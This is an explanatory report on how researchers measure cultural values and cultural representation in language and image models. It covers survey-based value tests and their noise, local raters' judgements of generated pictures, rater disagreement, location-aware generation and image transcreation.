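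Khan and colleagues also showed how one design choice can create a finding. An earlier study had reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in different countries without a neutral option, it favoured some countries. When they added a "no preference" option, it chose that every time.

A model can match a country's average survey answers without combining opinions as people there do. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, checked whether a model's answers to different questions are linked in the same way as people's. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. For the United States, the set-up with the closest averages used Mistral 7B, a small open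 model. But the pattern of links between its answers was 1.62 away from the American pattern, while no two of the countries compared were more than 0.95 apart.

### How much of a model's position is noise

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, a study from August 2026, repeated the map test with 12 models. They calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model m and question q:

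noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation, which measures how much a set of answers varies:

- σ_seed is the variation when the model answers the same prompt ten times.
- σ_prompt is the variation across 30 wordings of the instruction, in a neutral, friendly or combative tone.
- σ_culture is the variation between the 12 models' average answers to the question.

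When the ratio (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture is above 1, the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models. For example, if σ_seed is 0.3, σ_prompt is 0.6 and σ_culture is 0.8, the ratio is 1.13 and the pair fails. Adding the two kinds of noise is cautious. If they are independent, the usual formula puts the combined noise at √(0.3² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.67, so the ratio is 0.84 and the pair passes.

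Testing twelve models on ten questions gave 120 pairs. Three had no ratio because the model always refused to answer: Llama 3.1 8B on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model aimed at Arabic speakers, on national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad left these pairs out rather than recording the variation as zero, which would have made a model that never answers look perfectly consistent. Of the 117 valid pairs, 49 (42%) had a ratio above 1. GPT-4o failed on six of its ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o mini failed on only two.

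The map needs all ten answers, so Llama and AceGPT cannot be placed on it. This could become a common problem, because safety training tends to block answers to the questions that separate countries most. Rewording a question to avoid a refusal can also cause problems. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT had refused the official wording, the typical ratio for that question was 1.45, compared with 0.95 for the official wording.

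The Western lean persisted, with all ten models that had a position falling in the self-expression half of the map, including four Chinese ones. The models' exact positions are much less certain. Changing the tone of the instruction moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units, about as far as GPT-4o was from the average country in the study by Tao and colleagues, but moved Qwen2.5 3B by only 0.11.

The 42% figure is easy to misread because its formula treats differences between models, rather than countries, as the signal. If all 12 models gave nearly the same Western answer, even slight noise would produce a high ratio, although that answer would still differ clearly from Jordan's. The result is a reason to distrust rankings of models by culture, but it casts less doubt on the finding that models' answers are generally far from those of African and Islamic countries.

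### Whether survey answers predict behaviour

Few people use a chatbot to fill in questionnaires, so these scores matter mainly if they predict what a model does in ordinary use. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' answers on a values questionnaire with their choices in 3,000 dilemmas taken from requests for advice on Reddit. Each dilemma offered actions that reflected different values, such as security or self-direction. The correlation between answers and choices was low for both the models (0.32) and 47 American participants (0.41).

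The models also made almost identical choices in the dilemmas. Correlations between any two models were 0.99 or higher, whether their developers were American or Chinese, while correlations between people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The models had differed more on the questionnaire, Gemini 2.5 Pro in particular. Two models that differ on a values survey may therefore still give the same advice.

How well stated values predict choices can also depend on the country. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked models whether they agreed with 56 values in settings such as health care in Nigeria, then had them choose between an action that fitted each value and one that went against it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-4o mini scored 0.67 for the United States, 0.54 for Nigeria and 0.47 for the Philippines. These scores overstate the mismatch because the formula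 (F1) leaves out cases where the model agrees with a value and also acts on it. Statement and action differed in 15.5% of GPT-4o mini's cases.

Testing a model with scenarios instead of direct survey questions can even change its position on the same map. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) turned the survey's topics into two-option dilemmas, such as whether to support replacing religious holidays at work with elective ones. All three small open models they tested came out more secular and more self-expressive than in the direct survey. Part of the difference came from how the models handled the survey. Qwen answered 5 or 6 out of 10 40% of the time, and Llama refused up to 30% of the questions.

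A mismatch between survey and scenario answers does not prove that the survey is wrong, because the scenario may measure something else. When Dang and colleagues gave both the survey and the scenarios to 65 Vietnamese people, the answers were clearly related for only six of the ten topics. Similarly, Yao and colleagues found that in their four Asian communities, people's questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would put first in a concrete situation 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities also changed with the subject, with conformity ranking above self-direction on questions of law and rights but well below it on personal life choices.

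All these tests ask the model to choose from fixed options, which is still quite different from writing. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) uses a more realistic test, in which the model first rates which values it should encourage when advising a user, then writes the advice, once immediately and once after reasoning through four steps. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) scores the model's advice on matters such as arranged marriage and duty to parents as individualist or collectivist, without using questionnaire answers from the model. It then compares the advice with survey data from people in the same countries, which is closer to what a user in Lagos or Delhi would want to know.

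The evidence on stories is indirect. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared the morals that GPT-4o and people drew from the same stories. GPT-4o's morals overrepresented values that were common in people's, such as security and benevolence, and underrepresented rarer ones, such as power, achievement and pleasure. The study tested how GPT-4o interprets stories, not how it writes them, and did not compare these morals with the model's survey answers. A model could also score well on a survey and still have biases that direct questions miss, such as the shift towards men in generated media described earlier.

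Image models are even harder to measure because they cannot fill in a questionnaire. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) looks for visual evidence of Hofstede's six dimensions in generated images, using national scores as a reference. A commercial image service may include a language model that could take the survey, but that model only rewrites the prompt. Its answers would not show whether a picture of a Korean family will include the grandparents, or who will be cooking.

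## Evaluation by people from the societies depicted

People from the society shown in an AI-generated picture can point out what it gets wrong. In *CULTURALFRAMES* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025), people in Japan rated a picture of a family eating *osechi-ryori*, the traditional New Year dishes. The raters objected that the food looked like sushi, that people do not whiten their faces at New Year and that the family held their chopsticks strangely. GPT-4o, which graded the same picture as part of an automatic metric called VIEScore, described the osechi as prominent and the scene as authentic.

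Automatic scores miss errors such as food that looks only roughly right and clothing that is out of date. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which a woman from Punjab said that her mother and grandmother used to cover their heads, but that she no longer sees village women do so. A check of whether the clothing is Punjabi would pass pictures of village women with covered heads, because women there used to dress that way.

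A set of pictures can misrepresent a society even when no single picture is wrong. In *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) use the term "outsider's gaze" for pictures that show South Asia as foreigners have long portrayed it. A Pakistani participant in the later workshops complained that every man in the pictures had a beard and that there were no women, as if Pakistanis lived 200 years ago.

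Local judges can also notice who is missing from a set of pictures. A woman from Kashmir pointed out that a hijab may add diversity to pictures elsewhere, but that Muslims are the majority where she lives. She wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs, and women who are not Muslim. Comparing the pictures with a census would not reveal the absence of Muslim women without hijabs, because a census records religion but not whether women wear headscarves.

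### How CulturalFrames works

CulturalFrames, released in June 2025, is the largest of these studies. It covers family, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates in Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa.

Nayak and colleagues took descriptions of each country's customs from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website based on interviews with communities. GPT-4o turned these into short prompts, such as "Grandchildren touching grandfather's feet at an Indian temple". GPT-4o and Gemini removed unsuitable prompts, and three people from the country concerned then voted on whether each remaining prompt described something they might see there. This left 983 prompts, about 100 per country. The voters could reject prompts but not add any, so the benchmark covers only customs that the Atlas's editors chose to explain to Australians.

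Four models drew one picture per prompt: GPT-Image, Imagen 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Flux.1-dev. Imagen 3 refused 290 prompts, mainly because of rules against depicting children, and GPT-Image refused five. Three people from the country rated each of the 3,637 pictures, which made 10,911 ratings. They assessed:

- how well the picture matched the prompt (0, 0.5 or 1)
- whether it contained a stereotype
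- its visual quality (0, 0.5 or 1)
- its overall merit, from 1 to 5

Raters who scored the match below 1 had to explain what was wrong and say whether the fault lay in an explicit element, which the prompt mentions, or an implicit one, which a local person would expect anyway. In a prompt for a couple exchanging vows at a Hindu wedding, the bride and groom are explicit, while the priest and the sacred fire are implicit.

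### How often the pictures fell short

Raters gave less than full marks for the match 44% of the time. They attributed 50.3% of these lower ratings to explicit elements only, 31.2% to implicit elements only and 17.9% to both. The paper's headline figures of 68% for explicit failures and 49% for implicit ones count ratings attributed to both in each category, and are percentages of the lower ratings only. Across all ratings, raters reported an explicit failure about 30% of the time and an implicit one about 22% of the time.

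Surprisingly, models failed more often on things the prompt had asked for than on unstated expectations, but the two are hard to separate in practice. Raters often marked words such as "Iranian" or "Brazilian" as the explicit error because something specific to the country was missing or because they could not relate to the scene, so many of these complaints were about unstated expectations.

About two-thirds of comments from Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil concerned explicit elements, compared with only about a third from Japan and Iran, where raters mostly reported missing rituals, unsuitable clothes or the wrong setting. A test that checks only the words of the prompt would therefore miss more of what Japanese and Iranian users dislike.

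GPT-Image matched its prompts best, with an average score of 0.85, followed by Imagen 3 (0.79), Stable Diffusion (0.66) and Flux (0.63). This comparison uses only prompts that all four models accepted, so it leaves out many scenes with children, who often appear in pictures of families and festivals. Raters saw stereotypes in 10% to 16% of pictures, depending on the model. Those figures may be too low because cultural flattening is hard to spot in a single picture.

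One picture seems to be enough to reveal other faults. Nayak and colleagues generated four pictures for each of 20 prompts that had already drawn complaints, and for every prompt the same fault appeared in at least three of the four. For example, when the prompt asked for visitors removing their shoes outside a Hindu temple, all four pictures showed people with their shoes on.

### Agreement between raters, and with automatic metrics

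The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as the kappa scores for face labels:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Agreement between raters was 0.32 on how well the output matched the prompt, 0.28 on quality and 0.36 on the overall score. A figure of 0.32 means that raters disagreed about two-thirds as much as they would have by chance. Earlier benchmarks of this kind report similar or lower agreement.

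Raters sometimes agreed on a fault but disagreed about how serious it was. Two Chinese raters both wrote that a picture of the Laba Festival did not show Laba porridge, but one gave it 0 and the other 0.5.

Low agreement also limits how well any metric can do. The table shows how closely several metrics tracked the human ratings, using rank correlation, where 1 means that two sets of scores put the pictures in the same order:

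| Compared with a human rating | Match with prompt | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Another human rating | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| VIEScore (GPT-4o) | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| UnifiedReward's base model, before training as a judge | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Nayak and colleagues conclude that metrics track human judgement poorly. The metrics' agreement with raters is low, but the best ones do almost as well as a second local person. Their explanations are stronger evidence against them. Four language models scored how well VIEScore's reasons covered the raters' complaints, and the average was 2.19 out of 5. Giving VIEScore the instructions written for human raters raised this only to 2.37. A metric can evidently rank pictures almost as well as a person does without identifying what is wrong with them, so it is a poor guide to what to fix.

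Developers who optimise for a metric such as VIEScore may also mistake a higher score for a better picture. Nayak and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash add cultural detail to 200 low-scoring prompts, and the average score rose from 7.3 to 8.4 out of 10. They report no ratings of the new pictures by local people, so it is unclear whether local raters would have preferred them.

### The case for thick evaluation

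Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, who work at Google, argue that scores like these are too "thin", a term they borrow from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. A thin description of a wink records only that someone closed one eye, while a thick description explains whether it was a flirtation, a shared secret or a parody, which depends on who is winking at whom. Thick evaluation similarly records what a picture means to people who know the setting, and why.

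Researchers asked 37 people (11 in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India) to write image prompts about their own lives, such as a group of Punjabi women in front of a particular mosque in Lahore. The researchers generated the pictures, and each participant commented on their own set in private. Participants then met for four-hour workshops to compare their views and try new prompts. The researchers did not define a "good" representation because they wanted to see which standards people would use.

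The discussions produced five:

| Standard | What people ask | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Does a known object look as it should? | Models could not draw Colombo's Lotus Tower |
| Missingness | Is something typical absent? | Sri Lanka had no beaches, railway stations or post offices |
| Specificity | Does it belong to this group or region? | A sari looked northern, not Marathi |
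| Coherence | Do the parts fit together, and would people do this here? | People were boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship |
| Connotation | What does the picture suggest about us? | Beards on every man recalled Western stereotypes of Pakistanis |

Only incorrectness can be checked against a clear right answer, such as the real Lotus Tower. Judging the others takes progressively more social knowledge, which people could not always put into words. Several said only that a picture had the wrong "vibe". A scoring form would have no box for this, so an annotator using one might mark the picture "accurate".

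The earlier study by Qadri, Shelby and colleagues reached related conclusions with 36 people from Pakistan, India and Bangladesh. Each attended two 90-minute focus groups and reviewed pictures generated from four or five of the 120 prompts. They identified three broad failures in the models: not recognising South Asian subjects, defaulting to the region's dominant culture, and repeating tropes.

Neither study measures how often models fail, and the researchers do not claim otherwise. The workshops show which standards people use, but they have not yet shown that pages of discussion help developers build better models. They are also too slow to repeat for every new release in every country, since a meeting about a few pictures takes four hours.

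### A method that combines scores and discussion

In October 2025, *Back to the Communities* proposed a compromise, based on work with 59 people from 19 countries. The researchers had planned to turn a long list of cultural elements, from hairstyles to greetings, into a universal benchmark. At three online workshops, 34 participants helped to extend the list, but some warned against using it as a checklist. The researchers changed course and developed a six-step procedure:

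1. Evaluators write a short statement about who they are and how they belong to the culture.
2. Everyone agrees on the prompts.
3. Before seeing any pictures, evaluators write down what they expect and what would be wrong.
4. They generate at least three pictures per prompt.
5. Each evaluator scores every picture alone.
6. The group discusses the results.

Writing down what they expect before seeing a picture helps people because a plausible picture can change what they remember expecting. They can also use these notes to report what is missing, which is harder to notice than a mistake.

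Members of the research team and 16 outside evaluators tried the procedure on 312 Gemini pictures of Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. They found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures and considered about half of those demeaning. CulturalFrames found far fewer stereotypes, but it used different models and prompts, and its raters did not see several pictures for the same prompt or discuss them.

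Some of the scores would have been misleading on their own. Irish evaluators reported fairly positive feelings about pictures of families, but the discussion showed that they were laughing at how often the families had alcohol. One said that people must think the Irish do nothing but drink.

### CuRe and MAKIEVAL

Automatic tests can cover many more objects. For *CuRe*, Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) collected 300 cultural artefacts from 64 countries using Wikimedia's database, with 50 each for food, art, fashion, architecture, celebrations and people. Many are rare in training data. For example, DALL-E 3 drew Indian clay lamps (*diyas*) well, but its pictures of a *jebena*, an Ethiopian coffee pot, did not look like pottery even when the prompt named the country.

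CuRe tests how much help a model needs. When the prompt contained only the name "banku", a Ghanaian food made from dough, a model drew a bank. With "Ghana" added it drew a man, and only when the prompt also described banku as a type of dumpling did it draw food. One of CuRe's scores measures this without any reference photographs:

score = similarity(pictures from the name, pictures from the category)

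Pierogi, the Polish dumplings, scored 0.83 because pictures of "pierogi" closely resembled pictures of "dumpling". Banku scored 0.49. The score is an easy way to find words that a model handles poorly. Rege and colleagues report that their scores track human judgements better than existing metrics do.

But it does not measure whether the picture shows the right food. A model that drew the same generic dumpling for pierogi, banku and Indian modak would score almost perfectly on all three. A correct picture of banku, which is usually a smooth ball of dough served with soup or fish, might score worse because it looks unlike most dumplings. Rege and colleagues note that a Ghanaian would recognise the picture from the longest prompt as a generic dumpling.

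MAKIEVAL finds cultural entities in a model's writing, such as dishes and clothes, and links them to Wikidata, a database whose entries have names in many languages. It then scores the entities on granularity, diversity, specificity and consensus, which is whether a model mentions the same ones when it writes in different languages. Because the Korean and English names for a dish lead to the same Wikidata entry, the comparison needs no translation.

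High consensus across languages may mean that a model's knowledge does not depend on the language of the prompt, or that the model repeats the same cliché in every language. An entity's presence also does not show that the writer used it sensibly. The generated children's stories include "Hanbok" schools, but hanbok is real Korean clothing, so a link to Wikidata would not reveal anything odd.

### Turning local knowledge into a checklist

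Another approach is to have local people write the test and a model apply it. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (June 2026), Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues worked with 10 blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. In hour-long workshops, each group discussed pictures of two objects that matter to it. The researchers turned these discussions into lists of yes-or-no criteria, and a picture had to meet all of them to pass.

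These lists contained knowledge that was missing from GPT-4o's lists. GPT-4o's list for a braille notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which is little use to a blind person. Its list for a mridangam, a South Indian drum, left out the black circle, which participants from Tamil Nadu knew affects the drum's tone.

Johnson and colleagues then had GPT-4o apply the participants' lists to 50 pictures of each object, and compared its verdicts with those of a researcher from the community. They agreed on 78% to 88% of the pictures. This sounds good, but most of the pictures were bad, so a judge that rejected everything would also have agreed with the researcher most of the time:

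| Object | Passed by the researcher | GPT-4o's agreement | Agreement if a judge rejected everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu sari | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o did better than this only for the guide cane. It was reliable on colour (98% agreement on whether a cane was white) but not on shape or arrangement (39% agreement on whether the braille was valid). Newer models may do better. For now, the lists are probably more useful than the automatic judge, since a person can apply them too.

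### When people from the same society disagree

Johnson and colleagues also left highly contested criteria off the lists, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape, and they acknowledge that this risks reproducing the dominant view. Participants' verdicts differed on 33% of the workshop pictures.

Averaging ratings is a more common way to hide disagreement among raters. Suppose ten people in Delhi rate two generated pictures of a wedding from 1 to 5. The first shows a sweeper eating alone outside the gate. Seven raters find it accurate, but the other three, who come from the sweeper's community, find it demeaning. The second is a slightly dull picture of guests in a hall.

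| | Seven raters | Three raters | Average of all ten | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeper at the gate | 5 each | 1 each | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Guests in a hall | 4 each | 3 each | 3.7 | 3.5 |

The picture that three people find demeaning has the higher average score, and a majority vote would also approve it. Giving the two groups equal weight reverses the ranking, but this requires knowing which groups to compare. With only three raters per picture, as in CulturalFrames, there may be no one who objects among them. If 30% of the available raters belong to the smaller group, the chance that a picture gets none of them is 0.7³, or about 34%.

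In *Back to the Communities*, three Nigerians rated their satisfaction with a picture of "a person in Nigeria" at 4, 2 and 5, an average of 3.7. The one who gave it 2 also found it demeaning. She was the only woman in the group and the only one still living in Nigeria, and either fact might explain the difference.

In the Swiss group, the only German speaker gave a picture 1 out of 5 for coherence because it showed Bavarian lederhosen, while two French speakers gave it 4 and 5. Among the Korean evaluators, only the youngest objected to the repeated double eyelids, which she connected with pressure to look a certain way. Averaging the scores treats both responses as noise, although the German speaker caught a factual error that the others missed, and the Korean evaluator's objection reflected a difference in values.

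High agreement is therefore not always a good sign, because a researcher could raise it by recruiting people who resemble one another, and would learn less by doing so. The Pakistani group, all women in the same age range, had an average alpha of 0.53, the highest of the eight groups. The Nigerian group's average was −0.06, slightly worse than chance.

Larger samples show similar divisions. In CulturalFrames, raters aged 45 and over gave an average score of 0.68 for how well outputs matched the prompt, compared with 0.75 from those aged 18 to 24. In Chile, women gave an average of 0.80 and men 0.68, whereas in China men gave the higher scores.

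People can settle some disagreements about whether a picture is accurate by sharing facts about their own customs. Pakistani participants from the north described celebrating the spring festival of Nauroz, one with egg-breaking contests and another with music and sport, while a woman from Punjab had never heard of it in Lahore or Karachi.

Other disagreements remain because people want different things from the pictures. One participant in the same workshop thought that women in traditional clothes represented the culture better than a small Westernised minority would. Another replied that one picture in four could show a modern woman. A third preferred to keep the stray cats and electricity poles, but suspected that ambassadors would want spotless streets.

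### Who the raters are and what they earn

Nationality alone does not guarantee that a rater knows the culture depicted. Johnson and colleagues recruited Indian raters by state because people in Tamil Nadu may not recognise Kerala's racing boats. Nayak and colleagues used the recruitment website Prolific and required raters to have been born in the country, hold its nationality, have spent most of their childhood there and still live there. They dropped the current residence requirement for China to find enough people. CuRe's raters had to identify with the culture of their country of nationality.

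These rules exclude outsiders, but they don't produce a sample that represents the whole country. In the 2023 South Asian study, participants had to speak English, and 17 of the 36 were academics. The researchers warn that the group probably reflects urban, upper-class views. For the 2025 workshops, local partners chose people from different regions, religions and genders, but 30 of the 37 were under 35, and older people might have disagreed about which clothes are out of date.

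Whether to include the diaspora depends on what the evaluation is for. The 2023 study accepted people living abroad if they knew the country well, while CulturalFrames mostly excluded them. Irish evaluators abroad minded the repeated Guinness more than those in Ireland did, because it reminded them of unwelcome remarks from other people. They can judge well how a picture will affect Irish people overseas, but someone who left twenty years ago may be less reliable on what people now wear to a wedding in Dublin.

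Pay for participants varies widely. CulturalFrames paid $10 to $15 an hour. The 2023 study gave each participant the local equivalent of $300 for two focus groups and a survey. Johnson and colleagues paid £75 in the UK and 500 rupees, or about £5, in India for workshops of the same length. Lower prices in India explain only part of that difference. Johnson and colleagues also advise researchers to tell participants plainly what they can expect in return, since taking part may not lead to better pictures in any product.

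## Building systems that adapt to place

Local people can tell a developer what is wrong with a picture of their country, but the system still has to work out which country the user wants. A location-sensitive generator makes four decisions:

1. It gathers signals about place: any place that the prompt names, the language of the prompt, the user's settings and the location of the device.
2. It settles conflicts between the signals.
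3. It decides whether the request depends on place.
4. It adapts the output to one place, asks the user, or offers several versions.

This sequence combines methods that researchers have published separately, so results exist for each method but not for the full sequence. The third decision can come early, because conflicting signals do not matter if the output should be the same everywhere.

### A class photo requested in Portuguese from Japan

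Someone in Japan might ask an image generator in Portuguese for *uma foto de turma*, "a class photo". Pupils at Brazilian state schools often wear a T-shirt with the school's or city's emblem, most Portuguese state schools have no uniform, and Japanese secondary pupils commonly wear blazers or sailor-style uniforms. The user could be Brazilian, Portuguese or a Japanese person learning Portuguese, and might want a school in their home country, one in Japan, or one in Mozambique for an article.

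| Signal | In this case | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the prompt | None | Nothing | The model may fall back on its own default |
| Language | Portuguese | Brazil, which has about 20 times Portugal's population | Portuguese, Angolan and Mozambican users write it too, as do foreign learners |
| App setting | Brazilian Portuguese | A Brazilian user | The app may offer no other kind of Portuguese |
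| Device location | Japan | A Japanese school | Tourists and migrants may want a school at home |

Together, the signals suggest that the user is one of the about 200,000 Brazilians living in Japan. But even if that guess is correct, the system still doesn't know what the picture should show. Some Brazilian children in Japan go to Japanese schools and others to Brazilian ones, and the user may want a class in São Paulo. The system should also avoid treating the language and the app setting as independent evidence for Brazil, because both probably reflect the same habit.

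Whether a system should give more weight to a user's location or language depends on the request. If a user in Japan asks in Portuguese for the emergency number, location should override language, because a Brazilian number is useless there. If the same user asks for a picture, location is much weaker evidence of what they want. The benchmark by Mor-Lan and colleagues includes the emergency number question, but it cannot test this conflict because it gives the model no location and, for questions in Portuguese, has answers only for Brazil and Portugal.

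A place that the user names should override everything else. Naming a place helps, but it does not completely remove the default to American answers. When Mor-Lan and colleagues added labels such as "Locale: Mexico" to their questions, the more accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes were American answers.

A system can test whether a request depends on place by checking whether the right output would change if the place did. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) uses this idea to define ambiguous questions. One of its examples is when the school year starts, which is in February in Brazil, April in Japan and September in Portugal. A system could draft an answer for each likely place and compare the drafts. If the request were for a diagram of a water molecule, the drafts would all be the same, so the system could ignore the user's location.

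### When a question costs less than a guess

Asking is worthwhile when the question costs less than the expected cost of a wrong guess:

c < (1 − p) × L

Here c is the cost of answering the question, p is the probability of the likeliest place, and L is the cost of getting the wrong picture. Suppose that the chances for the class photo are 45% Brazil, 35% Japan, 10% Portugal and 10% somewhere else. Answering a question takes 10 seconds, choosing between two pictures takes 5, and replacing a wrong picture takes 60. These figures are invented, but they show how the choice changes with the situation:

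| Situation | Guess the likeliest place | Show the two likeliest | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| The class photo from Japan | 33 s | 17 s | 10 s |
| The same prompt from Brazil (95% Brazil, 2% Portugal) | 3 s | 7 s | 10 s |
| The class photo from Japan, if replacing it takes only 15 s | 8.3 s | 8 s | 10 s |

With these values, asking about the first picture is worthwhile unless one place is at least 83% likely. The calculation assumes the user will notice a mistake. A teacher who prints the wrong picture for 30 pupils loses more than a minute, so L should be higher for anything hard to correct later.

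An image agent from Google DeepMind uses a similar rule. In *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), a language model lists details a picture might contain and gives each a probability and an importance score. For a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, it might put the chance of American food at 9%. The agent asks about details that are both uncertain and important, such as the cuisine rather than the type of wood, and suggests answers to choose from.

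On VQAScore, an automatic measure of how well a picture matches a description, the agents' pictures scored at least twice as high within five rounds of questions as pictures made without questions. People preferred the agents' pictures in more than 80% of cases. But the automatic test used simulated users who had a particular picture in mind. A real user with only a vague idea has less to tell the agent and may lose patience before the fifth round.

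Current chatbots may ask too few clarifying questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. Instructions can address this. One prompt in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) tells the model to ask only about genuine ambiguities, put all its questions in one message, accept the answers as final, and not silently assume the best-known interpretation.

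For the class photo, a good question would be "Is the school in Brazil, Japan, Portugal or somewhere else, and how old are the pupils?" Asking "Are you Brazilian?" would be worse, since it is more intrusive and the answer would not show where the school is.

The system can also give an answer for each interpretation. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compares this approach with asking for clarification. It works well for short facts, such as when the school year starts in three countries. Several pictures take longer to generate, and the system has to choose the options from the signals. Models that list more answers also tend to add the American one, which wouldn't help this user.

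### Adapting an existing picture

Sometimes the user already has a picture and wants to adapt it for another audience, which is called image transcreation. Film studios have long done this by hand. In Pixar's *Inside Out*, the vegetable that disgusts the heroine is broccoli in the American version and bell pepper in the Japanese one. Khanuja, Ramamoorthy and colleagues (2024), in *An image speaks a thousand words, but can everyone listen?*, tested three ways of automating the process:

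- Direct editing: an image editor receives the picture and an instruction to make it culturally relevant to a country.
- Caption and edit: one model describes the picture, GPT-3.5 rewrites the description for the new country, and an editor changes the picture to match.
- Caption and retrieve: the system uses the rewritten description to search for a real photograph on websites with the country's domain, such as .jp for Japan.

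People from seven countries rated adapted versions of about 600 pictures, each showing a single thing such as a food or a bird. An adaptation succeeded if the picture had visibly changed, stayed in the same category and looked more local than before. The best method's success rate ranged from 5% for Nigeria to 30% for Japan. On 100 harder pictures from maths worksheets and children's stories, no method produced a successful adaptation for Portugal.

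Direct editing did worst, leaving many pictures unchanged and often painting others in the colours of the target country's flag. Turkish raters reported that some edits for Turkey had added turkeys. When Khanuja and colleagues asked for an American version of a picture of an American hamburger, the model covered the hamburger in flag colours, although it needed no change.

Retrieval produced the most local and natural pictures because it returned real photographs, but these often didn't serve the purpose of the original. One worksheet asked children to choose the larger of two ice creams, and the search for an Indian version returned a picture of only one sweet. Retrieval was also noisy for Nigeria, and it did worse for countries with less material online, including some of those that image models already cover least.

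These results are for models from early 2024. More recently, in *Beyond Translation*, Zhao, Zhang and Ignat (2026) adapted 6,315 memes between the United States and China. A vision-language model interpreted each joke and wrote a new caption, an image generator drew a new background, and a program combined them. Three people rated 628 of the adapted memes, giving them an average score of 4.07 out of 5. Adaptations from the United States to China scored higher than those in the other direction.

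The average of 4.07 does not show that the problem is solved. The three raters' averages were 4.42, 4.09 and 3.31, which gives a mean of 3.94, so the overall figure must have been calculated another way. All three knew both cultures well, and may have understood jokes that would puzzle someone who knew only one. Making a new meme is also easier than editing a worksheet, because the new picture does not have to keep the same number of objects or their positions.

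An adaptation's purpose determines what it should keep. *Towards Automatic Evaluation for Image Transcreation* (2024) uses cultural relevance, equivalent meaning and visual similarity as its criteria. An advertiser may accept a completely different scene if it suits the audience and keeps the brand. If a teacher wants a Brazilian version of a Japanese class photo for a counting exercise, the number of children has to stay the same.

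Retrieval can also help check a picture. *Exposing Blindspots* retrieves Wikipedia articles about the subject and country, has a language model turn them into yes-or-no questions, and has a vision model answer these from the picture. In the paper's tests of repeated editing, this method agreed with local raters on the best of four pictures 73.8% of the time and on the worst 83.7% of the time. Random choices would agree 25% of the time. But the raters tended to prefer the unedited picture, so a rule that always chose it as the best might also have done well.

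### Fine-tuning and country labels

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller collection, for example pictures of everyday life in Japan. It can make a model exaggerate what it has just learned. Malakouti, Ghadiyaram and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation*, therefore made the strength of the change adjustable:

cultural vector = parameters after fine-tuning − parameters before

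adapted parameters = original parameters + α × cultural vector

Unlike a steering vector, a cultural vector changes the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. The value α sets how strongly the vector is applied. At 0 the model is unchanged, and at 1 it is the same as the fine-tuned model.

Malakouti and colleagues made vectors for 16 countries with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 100 pictures per country that commercial models had generated. GPT-4o then scored pictures of social activities from 1 to 5 for cultural alignment, exaggeration and hallucination (wrong or irrelevant content). The combined score averages the three after reversing the last two, so that higher is better:

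| Model and test | Alignment | Exaggeration | Hallucination | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, main test | 3.44 | 2.28 | 1.92 | 3.75 |
| Adapted (α = 0.7), main test | 4.56 | 2.00 | 1.18 | 4.46 |
| Original, new activities | 3.42 | 2.35 | 1.99 | 3.69 |
| Adapted (α = 0.7), new activities | 3.70 | 2.44 | 1.79 | 3.82 |

The combined score rose by 0.71 in the main test but by only 0.13 on activities that were not in the training data, where exaggeration rose slightly. The model apparently learned much more about how to draw particular activities than about each country in general. A developer who wants good class photos would need class photos in the training data.

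Results also depend on the vector's strength (α). On the new activities, ordinary fine-tuning (α = 1) raised exaggeration to 2.78, and in the main tests a strength of 2 could produce incoherent pictures. Surprisingly, vectors from generated pictures improved alignment more than those from real photographs, and were preferred by local raters in 62.1% of comparisons. Generated pictures are easy to collect, but they can pass on the clichés of the models that made them.

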